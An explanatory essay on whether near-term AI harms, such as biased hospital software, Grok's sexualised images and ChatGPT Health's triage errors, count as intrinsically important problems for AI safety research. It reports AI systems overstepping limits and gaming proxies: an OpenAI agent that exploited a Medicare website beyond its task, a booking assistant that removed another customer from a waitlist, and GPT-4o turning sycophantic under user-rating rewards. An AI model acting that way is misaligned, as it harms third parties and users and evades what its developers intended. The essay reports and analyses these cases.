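# Whether near-term AI harms are intrinsically important problems for AI safety researchers

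## The dispute and the terms it uses

AI safety is research on preventing or reducing harm from artificial intelligence. Researchers in the field disagree about near-term harms, which come from AI systems that are already in use or soon will be. Examples include a hiring program that marks down women, a chatbot that invents medical facts, and an image generator that produces fake photographs of real people. Some researchers think these harms are safety problems in their own right. Others agree that the harms matter, but think that because the field is small, its researchers should work on them only when they rank high enough against catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes death or loss of human control on a very large scale.

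### The exchange of December 2022

The question took this form on 13 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Paul Christiano published a post titled "AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications". Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, a small group doing mostly theoretical work. He uses "alignment" to mean the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want. He works on it mainly because he thinks an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, is reasonably likely if nobody solves it. He wrote that researchers can test alignment methods on existing systems and learn from the results, but he worried that companies would use the same methods to make chatbots extremely inoffensive, and that people who disliked the chatbots would come to dislike alignment too.

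Stephen Casper replied the same day in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, which he called "a reply but not an objection". His list of near-term applications included self-driving cars, recommender systems, search engines, AI weapons, cybersecurity, unemployment, bias and the misuse of text and image generators. He gave three reasons for working on them: harms short of existential risk are "still intrinsically important AI safety issues", the work would produce tools and laws that people could reuse when the stakes are higher, and it would win the field allies among its critics. Only the first reason holds regardless of what happens to catastrophic risk; the other two are instrumental, because they justify the work by its effect on something else.

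The first commenter called the claim about intrinsic importance true as stated, but thought that emphasising it could mislead, because a problem must still pass the usual test of importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how few people already work on it) and tractability (how much progress further work would make). Casper did not dispute this. He replied that if intrinsic importance were the only reason for near-term work, that work would probably be like many other worthy causes, short of the top tier. He saw it as "icing on the cake" added to the other two reasons. The commenter still objected that the post put this reason first, when he would have put it last.

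Christiano also commented in the thread, and he too conceded a good deal. He wrote that some near-future applications of alignment were plausible top priorities for an altruist, and that he agreed with the post's most important claims. He mainly wanted people to be clear about the purpose of his own research. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the post also appeared, a reader doubted that Casper's title followed from his arguments. Casper explained that by "separate" he had meant "disjoint", and that he pictured two circles with substantial overlap.

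So Christiano and Casper disagreed less than their titles suggest. They were also talking about slightly different things. Christiano's title is about alignment, a technical problem, while Casper's list includes unemployment and weapons, which a perfectly aligned system could make worse.

### Alignment, existential risk and longtermism

Alignment in Christiano's sense concerns what a system is trying to do, not how well it does it or whether anyone should want it done. A hiring program that rejects women because its owner wanted women rejected is aligned with its owner, but harmful. If the owner wanted the best candidates and the program learned to copy a prejudice from old personnel files, one could call it misaligned, though it is debatable whether such software tries to do anything.

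Others use "alignment" more loosely. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe it as the degree to which an AI system does what we want, and add that people disagree about what "what we want" means. They also find the word euphemistic in some uses. "Misalignment" is a mild term for what happens to a person who loses a job or a loan because of a biased program.

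An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other outcome that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Casper uses this meaning in the phrase "non X-risks". Existential risks are the extreme end of catastrophic risks, a category that also includes risks of very large disasters from which humanity could recover. Bristow and colleagues note that researchers in AI ethics sometimes use "existential" more broadly, for threats to the existence of particular people or communities, so two people can agree about a harm but disagree about whether it is existential.

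The same paper loosely defines longtermism as the view that a person living in the far future deserves as much moral weight as a person living today. If the future could hold very many people, extinction would prevent all of their lives, so even a small cut in its probability looks enormously valuable. Many people came to AI safety through this reasoning, often by way of effective altruism, a movement and strand of moral philosophy concerned with doing the most good with the resources one has. The test that Casper's commenter applied also comes from effective altruism. But a person who gives future generations no weight can still put preventing extinction first if they think it is likely enough and near enough, because it would kill everyone now alive.

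### AI ethics and AI safety

The term "AI ethics" here refers to the research community that studies fairness, accountability and transparency in deployed systems, and leaves out much of the moral philosophy of machines. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) trace this community to an older tradition of research on what algorithms do to society, which gained momentum when deployed systems began to produce visible, documented harms. Lists of ethical principles followed, as did two prominent conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). The community puts unusual weight on the experience of the people the systems affect.

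AI safety took shape over the same years, from the mid-2010s, and focused at first on alignment. Bo and colleagues trace the field's ideas to Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on the danger that a machine with general intelligence would pose to humanity's survival. Critics have said that the field's ties to effective altruism and longtermism made it ideologically uniform and shut out outsiders. Partly in response, it has since expanded to cover AI governance and the safety of whole systems, including the people and institutions around a model.

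A founding research director of the UK government's AI Safety Institute recalls, in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their worry respectable, by grouping it with problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This partly worked. Yarin Gal, who held the same post at the institute, was happy to describe his work as AI safety but did not accept the label "AI existential safety", which was popularised by people who wanted to undo this broadening. "AI safety" has since drifted back towards meaning existential safety. This is one participant's memory, and the motive is hard to check, but a broad definition did circulate early. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential agenda-setting paper of 2016, described the field's subject as unintended and harmful behaviour in badly designed real-world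 systems, which covers much besides extinction.

The term "AI safety" is used in two senses. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no consensus in practice about what makes a research topic part of the field. Stated definitions are usually broad. Wikipedia's, which they quote, covers accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI systems, and so easily includes a biased hiring program. Yet many researchers, they argue, speak and act as though the field were only or mainly about catastrophes from future systems, and treat bias or privacy as marginal. Casper uses both senses within a single discussion. His post treats bias as an AI safety issue, but it also treats "AI safety and longtermism" as one community with one set of critics, and in the comments he urges more engagement with people who don't identify themselves as "AI Safety" researchers.

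The two communities quarrelled publicly a few months after his exchange with Christiano. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who also worked on AI's risks to society objected that the letter gave speculative dangers too much attention and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. The labels for the two sides became more established around then. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a "highly fractured" research community in 2023, with an "AI-Ethics community" that cared mainly about immediate impacts and an "AI-Safety community" that cared about existential threats. It says the two were often opposed despite some shared concerns.

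Bristow and colleagues regard this picture as a caricature that people mistake for an accurate description. Members of each camp disagree with one another, the camps overlap, and many people fit neither. But they think some differences are real. One of the deepest is that people on the safety side expect that someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents beyond human control if the technology keeps developing, while people on the ethics side think this is negligibly likely in the foreseeable future, or impossible. The two sides also differ in values. The safety side leans towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future people, while the ethics side leans towards protecting those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

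The split is partly visible in published research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) presents a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, which shows that the two fields are largely separate, with fragile links between them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the topics they cover. Bias, fairness, labour conditions and the environment feature much more in ethics research. The distinctive topics in safety research are methods for working out how a neural network operates internally, making a model unlearn something, and monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

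In *Whose Safety?* (2026), research on catastrophic risk accounts for 28 of 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3 percent. The abstracts tend to name what a model does, such as producing a bad output or giving way to an attack, and 37 percent of them describe no harm of any kind. The 1.3 percent probably understates how many of these researchers have catastrophe in mind, since someone who studies how to monitor a model's reasoning may not say in the abstract what they are afraid of. Still, many people who publish as safety researchers evidently work on something other than extinction. Documented harms to Black communities in hiring and health, meanwhile, are mostly labeled "bias" and published as ethics research, whether or not definitions of safety would cover them.

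Christiano and Casper avoid the worst hostility of this dispute. Bo and colleagues cite a study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh that found four ways the communities deal with each other: radical confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and critical bridging. Christiano's post reads like a friendly case for coexistence in separate compartments, and Casper's reads like a case for critical bridging.

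### Three questions

The phrase "intrinsically important AI safety issues" contains two claims, that near-term harms matter and that they are AI safety issues. Casper uses both to support a third, that people in the field should work on these harms. It helps to consider the three claims separately.

Suppose an employment agency sorts applications with a program that ranks women below equally qualified men, and it asks a safety researcher to spend a year finding and removing the bias. She agrees that the harm matters, because women are losing jobs they should have had, and that would be bad even if nobody had ever worried about machines getting out of control. She also agrees that the project counts as AI safety, since an AI system is doing the harm and the project would stop it. She still declines, because she would have to drop her work on catching AI models that behave well only during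 tests. She believes that work bears on a far larger harm, and hardly anyone else could take it over. Fairness researchers know the methods for removing bias better than she does, and the agency's lawyers are already telling it to fix the program. She may be wrong about any of this, but declining the project is consistent with believing that the harm matters and that the project counts as AI safety.

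A colleague who reserves "AI safety" for catastrophes could also deny that the hiring tool is a safety problem but still spend the year on it, because he is good at such work and thinks it worth doing. Few people in this exchange seem to deny outright that near-term harms matter, though one reader of Casper's post on the Effective Altruism Forum came close, calling concerns about AI bias "intellectually weak".

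Each question depends on different considerations. Whether the harms matter is a moral question, and the answer also depends on facts about who gets hurt and how badly. Whether they count as AI safety depends on how the field is defined, which has practical effects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a discipline affect who collaborates with whom, whom outsiders treat as an expert, and whose concerns come up when governments ask for advice. What a particular researcher should do depends on the alternatives, what other people are already doing, and what she is good at.

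Much of the bad feeling seems to come from mistaking an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. For example, a safety researcher says that she doesn't work on bias, and someone who does hears that bias is unimportant. Otherwise sympathetic people outside the field told Casper that they felt dismissed and were more hesitant to get involved. His first commenter wrote that declining to recommend a cause for extra effort is different from saying it doesn't matter, and that work to make systems less deceptive and less racist "seems pretty great". In the other direction, another reader on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that Casper seemed to imply that near-term harms deserve about as much care as long-term ones, but had argued only that they deserve some.

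What to work on also depends on who is deciding. A researcher with one year to give has to choose, but a funder or a whole field can divide its effort. It might sensibly want a few people working on hiring tools even if most of its members would individually be right to turn the agency down.

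## Which harms are meant by near-term

Lists of near-term harms vary by author. Casper's ranged from bias to weapons and unemployment. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, also mentions disputes over intellectual property and the energy that AI systems consume. But four kinds cover most of the usual examples: bias and unfairness, misuse, unreliability, and harm to users' wellbeing. Researchers have measured at least one case of each, though not always the harm itself.

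### Four kinds of harm

A system is biased or unfair when it treats one group of people worse than another group that is alike in the ways that should matter. The standard example comes from a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, which examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra nursing and closer attention. The software gave every patient a risk score, and the hospital in the study automatically put forward anyone in the top 3 percent.

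The researchers used the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients to compare the number of chronic illnesses among people with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic referral, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The software, which did not use race, predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients because they received less care. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of automatic referrals. The researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5 percent if Black and white patients with the same score had been equally sick.

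The manufacturer reproduced the result on its own national data and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted illness as well as cost, which reduced the disparity by 84 percent in testing. Although that was seven years ago and the software was primitive compared with a current chatbot, the study still comes up in policy debates. Obermeyer was a witness at a later Senate Finance Committee hearing, recorded in *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*. A 2024 federal rule also required hospitals and insurers that take federal money to look for discrimination in their decision tools and make reasonable efforts to reduce it.

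Misuse is harm that someone deliberately causes with an AI system. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found they could reply to a woman's photograph and get Grok, xAI's chatbot, to post a version with most of her clothes removed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced over eleven days. It estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The group did not examine the users' requests, so its estimate mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who do not exist.

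X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. Calling this "misuse" blames users, which seems only partly fair, since xAI built the feature and left it running while the pictures spread.

Unreliability is failure at a task that people depend on a system to do, when nobody intends any harm. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health care, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). Researchers tested ChatGPT Health, a feature made for such questions, on simulated patients and compared its advice with doctors' judgements of how urgently each patient needed care. In more than half of the emergencies, it advised staying at home or booking a routine appointment,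 according to RTTNews' *Independent review raises safety concerns over ChatGPT Health feature*. In one scenario, 84 percent of its responses directed a woman who was struggling to breathe to a future appointment. It also told nearly 65 percent of the patients who were in no danger to seek urgent care. It was much more likely to play down symptoms if the description included a friend who thought they were nothing serious.

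OpenAI replied that it welcomed independent evaluation, but that the test might not fully represent how people use the product. This is a reasonable point about the size of the harm, because the patients were imaginary, and a real patient might add details or ignore the advice. The researchers also tested the system at a single point in time, and OpenAI keeps changing it. So the study gives an error rate under test conditions, but nobody knows how many sick people stayed at home because of a chatbot.

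Harm to users' wellbeing is damage to their mental health or emotional life. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) defines it more broadly, to include effects that weaken a person's ability to regulate their own emotions, whether or not the person recognises the effect as harmful. It stresses that a system can do this in normal use, with no malicious user and no malfunction. This kind of harm overlaps with unreliability. For example, the test of ChatGPT Health also found that it missed signs of a suicidal crisis, as indicated by the title of *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

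The largest numbers come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small differences in method could change the estimate a lot.

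The figure shows how often the chatbot's reply might matter, but not that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. About 5 percent of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so many such people will write to a service with 800 million users, however it responds. OpenAI updated its default model that month to recognise distress and direct people to professional help. On OpenAI's own test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new version behaved as intended 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent.

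Courts are now considering claims that chatbots caused deaths. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to do so. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death. A court can examine one person's conversations, which provide detail that a percentage of all users does not, but it still has to decide what would have happened without the chatbot.

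### Harms that are hard to count

None of these four numbers is a count of people harmed. Obermeyer's team compared illnesses, the campaign group counted pictures, the testers of ChatGPT Health counted wrong answers, and OpenAI counted users whose conversations showed certain signs. The hospital study comes closest, because a patient either gets an automatic referral or doesn't.

Demeaning portrayals of a group are harder still to measure. In 2015 Google's photo software labelled a picture of two Black friends "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped using the label. The label repeated an old racist insult and reached everyone who read about it, so counting it as one error among billions of correctly sorted photographs would miss what was wrong with it. Fairness researchers call this a representational harm, to distinguish it from an allocative harm, in which someone loses a job, a loan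 or a place in a care programme. An allocative harm usually leaves a record that someone can check, while a representational harm may leave only a change in how people see a group, or in how its members see themselves.

Ifländer and colleagues describe a related problem with software that infers people's feelings. If it regularly attributes certain emotions to members of one group, they may start to hide what they feel, or stop letting themselves feel it. The more this constrains them, the less evidence of it appears in the data.

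Some harms also build up too slowly for ordinary tests to catch, because those tests usually check one reply at a time. Ifländer and colleagues cite the suicide of a teenager to whom a recommendation system had shown more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content, no single one of which would explain the death. They also describe harm to people who never use the system, such as the friend of someone whose chatbot always agrees with him. In one experiment they cite, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot (one that flatters and agrees regardless of the merits) became surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict.

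Researchers can study some of this indirectly, by comparing people before and after they use a system or by reading long conversations in full. Ifländer and colleagues cite an analysis of chat logs from users with bad outcomes, in which the chatbot was sycophantic in more than 70 percent of messages. But those users were in the sample because something had gone wrong, so the figure doesn't measure how common the problem is. A comparison that includes only countable harms will leave out much of what AI ethics researchers care about, though this doesn't show that the uncounted harms are large.

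### What "near-term" runs together

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) shows that people use "near-term" to refer to several things besides time, sometimes within one definition. It quotes an author who defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that arise only or mostly with much more advanced AI. That definition switches from time to the level of technology.

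Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions, each a matter of degree. Capability is how advanced the AI system is. Impact, in their sense, is how soon the consequences for society come. Certainty is how well people understand the problem, as opposed to speculating about it. Extremity is how large and severe the effects are. Only capability and impact concern time. Prunkl and Whittlestone think certainty and extremity are better understood as reasons researchers have for choosing one problem over another.

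The four measured cases come out like this:

| Case | Capability | Impact | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital algorithm | Low; it computed a risk score | Soon, with possible lasting damage to health | High for the gap in referrals | Serious for a patient denied care; similar tools sorted roughly 200 million Americans a year |
| Grok images | A modern image generator | Immediate, though copies persist | Good for the number of images, poor for how many show real people | Grave for some victims; millions of images |
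| ChatGPT Health | A modern chatbot | Hours or days after bad advice | Good for errors in tests, poor for injuries | Possible death; number unknown |
| Suicidal users | A modern chatbot | Perhaps weeks or months of conversation | Fair for the number of users, poor for causation | Alleged deaths; about 1.2 million users a week show signs |

The capability column fits the label "near-term" well enough, since all these systems exist. The certainty column is more mixed than critics of research on existential risk usually assume. They often call that research speculative and contrast it with harms that are known and real. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody has observed a superintelligent system taking over, but present harms can also be poorly understood.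 For example, people are talking to ChatGPT now, and it is still uncertain whether those conversations drive people to suicide.

Impacts don't divide neatly either, because existing systems can have effects that last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that the usual split leads researchers to neglect these effects. They ask whether the injustices of current algorithms could become irreversible, and how data-hungry applications are affecting people's expectations of privacy. The hospital algorithm uses simple technology, but its consequences could also last a very long time. If it denies a patient extra care this year, her recorded costs may stay low, and next year's score depends on those costs. Prunkl and Whittlestone focused most of their own research on problems like this because others had neglected them.

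The four cases are less extreme than the catastrophes that safety researchers fear, even though some of the cases involve deaths. No plausible version of the hospital algorithm ends with humanity losing control of its future. This is the difference that the two sides mostly care about, though how much weight it deserves is a separate question.

Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example of people mistaking one dimension for another. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the risk in advance.

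### The objection to "long-term"

Häggström wants people to stop using "near-term" and "long-term" for the concerns of AI ethics and AI safety, because "long-term" has become misleading. As late as 2020 and 2021, estimates usually put AI's transformation of civilisation decades away. The most ambitious analysis of that period, by Ajeya Cotra, had a median of about thirty years. By June 2024, when Häggström was writing, many estimates had fallen below ten years. He thought it was confusing to call something long-term when many leading experts thought it might happen within the decade.

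Forecasts have moved further since then. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", reports that all its forecasters now think AI good enough to replace the best human AI researchers will more likely than not arrive during 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress substantially. They put the chance that AI outperforms top experts at nearly every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. This group has long expected faster progress than most, and it may be wrong again about the year. Häggström's objection would still hold in that case, because it requires only a serious possibility that the systems arrive soon. The new forecasts weaken Etzioni's argument from the survey but don't affect Bostrom's.

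Bristow and colleagues make a similar complaint about "near-term". They argue that the word wrongly suggests bias and inequality will pass, when both will be around for the foreseeable future. It can also make the people who work on these problems seem short-sighted, while "long-term" flatters those who work on long-term harms.

If the forecasts are roughly right, a catastrophe could also be literally near-term, because a company might soon deploy a system that could escape human control and cause one. But someone who says that safety researchers should concentrate on near-term harms almost certainly means the ordinary harms from AI products, as opposed to an enormous, perhaps irreversible disaster. "Near-term" is a workable name for these ordinary harms only as long as nobody infers that the disaster must be far away.

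### Two cases that fit both descriptions

Some recent incidents are hard to assign to either side. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model aimed to please users, not only by flattering them but also by validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. In an example from *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT supplied lines celebrating hunger. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode (copied on the Longterm Wiki).

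Training caused the sycophancy. OpenAI has the model write responses to prompts, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers to good ones. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

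OpenAI's checks mostly missed the sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch checks tested for sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. By Sunday 27 April staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

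The sycophancy in the GPT-4o update is a near-term harm to users' wellbeing. OpenAI connected the behaviour to mental health and emotional over-reliance, though it did not say how many people had been harmed. Adam Raine died two weeks before the update, so it cannot explain his death. But OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the plaintiffs in several later lawsuits blame that model's agreeableness.

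It was also an alignment failure in a fairly strict sense. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The company rewarded a stand-in for what it wanted, got more of the stand-in, and did not notice before release because its tests had the same blind spot. Researchers who worry about catastrophe have long described this pattern and expect it to be much more dangerous in a more capable system. The release was an ordinary product mistake too, since managers overruled their testers to put the model out and then fixed it within days, but the model behaved as it did because of the reward signals.

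The second incident happened less than fourteen months later, in the early morning of 19 June 2026, Australian time. An OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents released in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from a government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then tried the Medicare site. There it found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server.

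The direct damage seems to have been slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", in remarks quoted by Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Part of the anger was about delay. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it wrote to an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff there first saw the message the next day.

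Nobody had asked the agent to break into anything. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said its models had accessed government sites in unauthorised ways during internal training and evaluation. In response to the breach of a statistics website, the Australian government plans to create an AI safety regulator and a duty to report serious incidents quickly. These would include "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with developers' intentions, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Researchers coined the term to describe hypothetical machines.

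The Medicare breach is a mixed case on Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions. The impact was immediate, the facts are fairly certain and the harm was small, all of which suggest "near-term". But the agent showed a kind of capability that people used to call "long-term". When it met a barrier, it looked for another route, and found and exploited a security flaw without instructions to do so. The case also fits the definition of near-term harm poorly, because the agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards, not a deployed product, and it still affected an outside organisation. Agents that companies test with internet access can therefore cause harm before they are deployed.

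Much smaller incidents can follow the same pattern. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant asked to book gym classes had reserved them earlier than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. Australia's signals intelligence agency treated this as an example of goal misalignment (ASD, 2026). The customer who lost their place was a victim of misalignment, though only a gym class was at stake.

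Some near-term harms overlap with alignment in this way more than others. The hospital algorithm overlaps more than its reputation as a bias case suggests. Its designers wanted to find the sickest patients, used cost as a stand-in for sickness, and got software that was good at predicting cost. Something similar happened with the thumbs-up ratings. ChatGPT Health's errors look more like plain incompetence, although its tendency to defer to a reassuring friend resembles sycophancy. The overlap is weakest for Grok, because users asked for sexualised pictures and got them. Making Grok better at following its users' wishes would have made the harm worse.

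## What it means for a problem to be intrinsically important

Philosophers call something intrinsically good if it is good for its own sake. Removing bias from a hospital program is not good in that way, and neither is any other research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* explains the idea with a series of questions. Someone asks why it is good to help people in need, and a friend answers that it is good for their needs to be met. Asked why that is good, the friend might say that it brings them pleasure. Eventually the friend has to say that something is good in itself, and everything earlier in the series is good because of it.

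A researcher who repaired the hospital algorithm could go through the same steps. The repair gets extra nursing to the sickest patients, the nursing keeps them healthier, and healthier people suffer less and live longer. She could give no further reason why less suffering and longer life are good, and she would not need one.

Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, separates two contrasts that are easy to confuse. Something has final value if it is valuable as an end, and instrumental value if it is a means to something else. Something has intrinsic value if its value comes from its own nature, and extrinsic value if its value comes from elsewhere. People usually oppose "intrinsic" to "instrumental", which mixes the two contrasts. Korsgaard's example is a beautifully enamelled frying pan. People may value it for its own sake, but only because of the part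 it plays in their lives, so its value is both final and extrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts the distinction but still uses "intrinsic" for final value, because philosophers have long done so.

A patient's wellbeing has final value, and research that protects it has instrumental value. Research on catastrophic risk also has instrumental value. An AI takeover would be terrible because of what would happen to people, and a method for catching deceptive models is good as a means of preventing it. So the distinction between final and instrumental value doesn't separate research on near-term harms from research on catastrophic risk. When Casper calls near-term harms intrinsically important, he must mean that they are important apart from any effect that work on them has on catastrophic risk.

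Fairness complicates this slightly. William Frankena's long list of intrinsic goods, which the encyclopedia reproduces, includes the just distribution of goods and evils. If Frankena was right, a program that gives Black patients lower priority for care is bad both because it leaves sick people without care and because it distributes care unjustly. The injustice would remain even if the total amount of illness stayed the same. But the unjust distribution is part of the harm, and the research is still a means of ending that harm.

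### The subtraction test

One way to check whether near-term harms are intrinsically important is to ask whether there would still be a reason to work on them if the work taught researchers nothing about later systems and won the field no allies. This question sets aside Casper's two instrumental reasons. To be fair, it should also set aside any damage that near-term work might do to alignment research, such as the backlash Christiano worried about.

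In 1903, G. E. Moore proposed a precursor to the subtraction test, which was to imagine a thing existing in complete isolation and judge whether its existence would be good. A repaired hospital program would be worthless in complete isolation, since there would be no patients. The subtraction test is less drastic because it keeps the patients and removes only the link to catastrophic risk.

The hospital algorithm is clearly an intrinsically important problem, since Obermeyer's team had good reason to expose it even if nobody ever builds a more dangerous machine. The errors of ChatGPT Health are also intrinsically important if they keep sick people at home. So is the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because of what flattery may do to vulnerable users, although much of the interest in it came from what it suggested about training. The Medicare breach did little direct damage, so it matters mostly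 as evidence of what such agents will do. The customer who lost a place in a gym class was harmed, but only slightly.

So the near-term incidents that most resemble what alignment researchers fear can have the least intrinsic importance, while an incident involving primitive scoring software has a great deal. Someone who wants the field to take near-term harms seriously for their own sake should probably choose examples like the hospital case.

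Passing the test shows only that there is some reason to do the work. A misspelled street name in a navigation app also passes, since correcting it would save somebody a wrong turn. For near-term harms to be a first-class concern, meaning that a field accepts them as sufficient reason for research, they must also be important enough, and their importance must be a reason for that field to work on them.

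### Casper's first reason as an argument

Casper supports his claim about intrinsic importance in two sentences. Set out as premises, they come to something like this:

1. An altruist should care about important harms short of extinction, for the same reason that she should care about health, wealth, development and animal welfare.
2. Near-term AI harms include important harms short of extinction.
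3. Therefore near-term AI harms are important AI safety issues.

The premises are hard to deny, and they show that an altruist should care about near-term AI harms. But neither premise mentions AI safety, so the conclusion needs another premise about what "AI safety" covers. Even with that premise, the argument wouldn't show who should do the work.

Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, and an altruist should care about it for exactly the reason Casper gives, but nobody concludes that AI safety researchers should work on it. His comparison with health and development makes the first premise very persuasive, but it also places near-term AI harms among the good causes that most AI researchers leave to other people. Casper seems to have seen this, since he conceded to his first commenter that the reason would probably not make near-term work a top priority by itself.

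An argument that safety researchers should work on near-term AI harms must show more than that these harms are important. It must also show that a safety researcher has a reason to work on them that she doesn't have to work on malaria, and that this reason is strong enough to compete with her reason to work on catastrophic risk. The most likely candidates are responsibility, justice, the claims of identified people and special expertise. Varying the details of a single case can test all four.

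### The triage case

An emergency department uses a program to decide which patients see a doctor first. The program underrates heart attacks in women because its training data contained too few such cases. Of the roughly 20,000 women who come to the department each year, about five die because a doctor sees them too late. A safety researcher who learns of this could repair the program in a week, and if she doesn't, nobody else will for a year. She had planned to spend that week on a test for AI models that hide their intentions, and the test would reduce catastrophic risk very slightly. The repair would teach her nothing she could use on later systems.

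Most people will probably think she should repair the program. Someone who always wants to do the most good would first ask how much good she could expect to do by spending the week on the other work, but saving five lives with a week's work is very good by ordinary standards.

Her reason, though, has little to do with AI. If a week of telephone calls would get the department a machine that saved the same five women, she would have just as much reason to make the calls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* calls duties like this natural duties, which everyone owes to everyone. Its example is a customer in a bar who knows that somebody has poisoned the next person's drink. He has to warn her because he knows, and anybody else who knew would have the same duty. Similarly, the researcher's week in the emergency department shows that she should sometimes interrupt her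 work for an easy rescue, whatever her profession.

### Responsibility

Now suppose she wrote the triage program herself before moving into safety research. Her reason to repair it becomes stronger and more personal. *The Possibility of Special Duties* (1986) describes obligations that fall on one agent alone because of their identity, ties to other people or past conduct. She would be correcting her own work rather than doing the women a kindness, as a stranger would be.

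She might answer that she could not have foreseen the bias. Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that she would still owe the patients a response. On most accounts, people are to blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, that it might happen. With AI systems it can be hard to find anyone who meets both conditions, because many people contribute and nobody can fully predict the result. Goetze compares the developers with the parents of a child who angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at dinner. The parents didn't do it, but there would be something wrong with them if they scolded the child and went on eating. They should apologise, check whether the cousin is hurt and help clean up.

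Goetze calls this connection moral entanglement. A developer chooses the data, decides what the training rewards and judges when the system is ready, so it is unclear where her agency ends and the system's behaviour begins. This gives her reason to do much of what a guilty person would have to do, such as making amends and helping the people harmed understand what happened.

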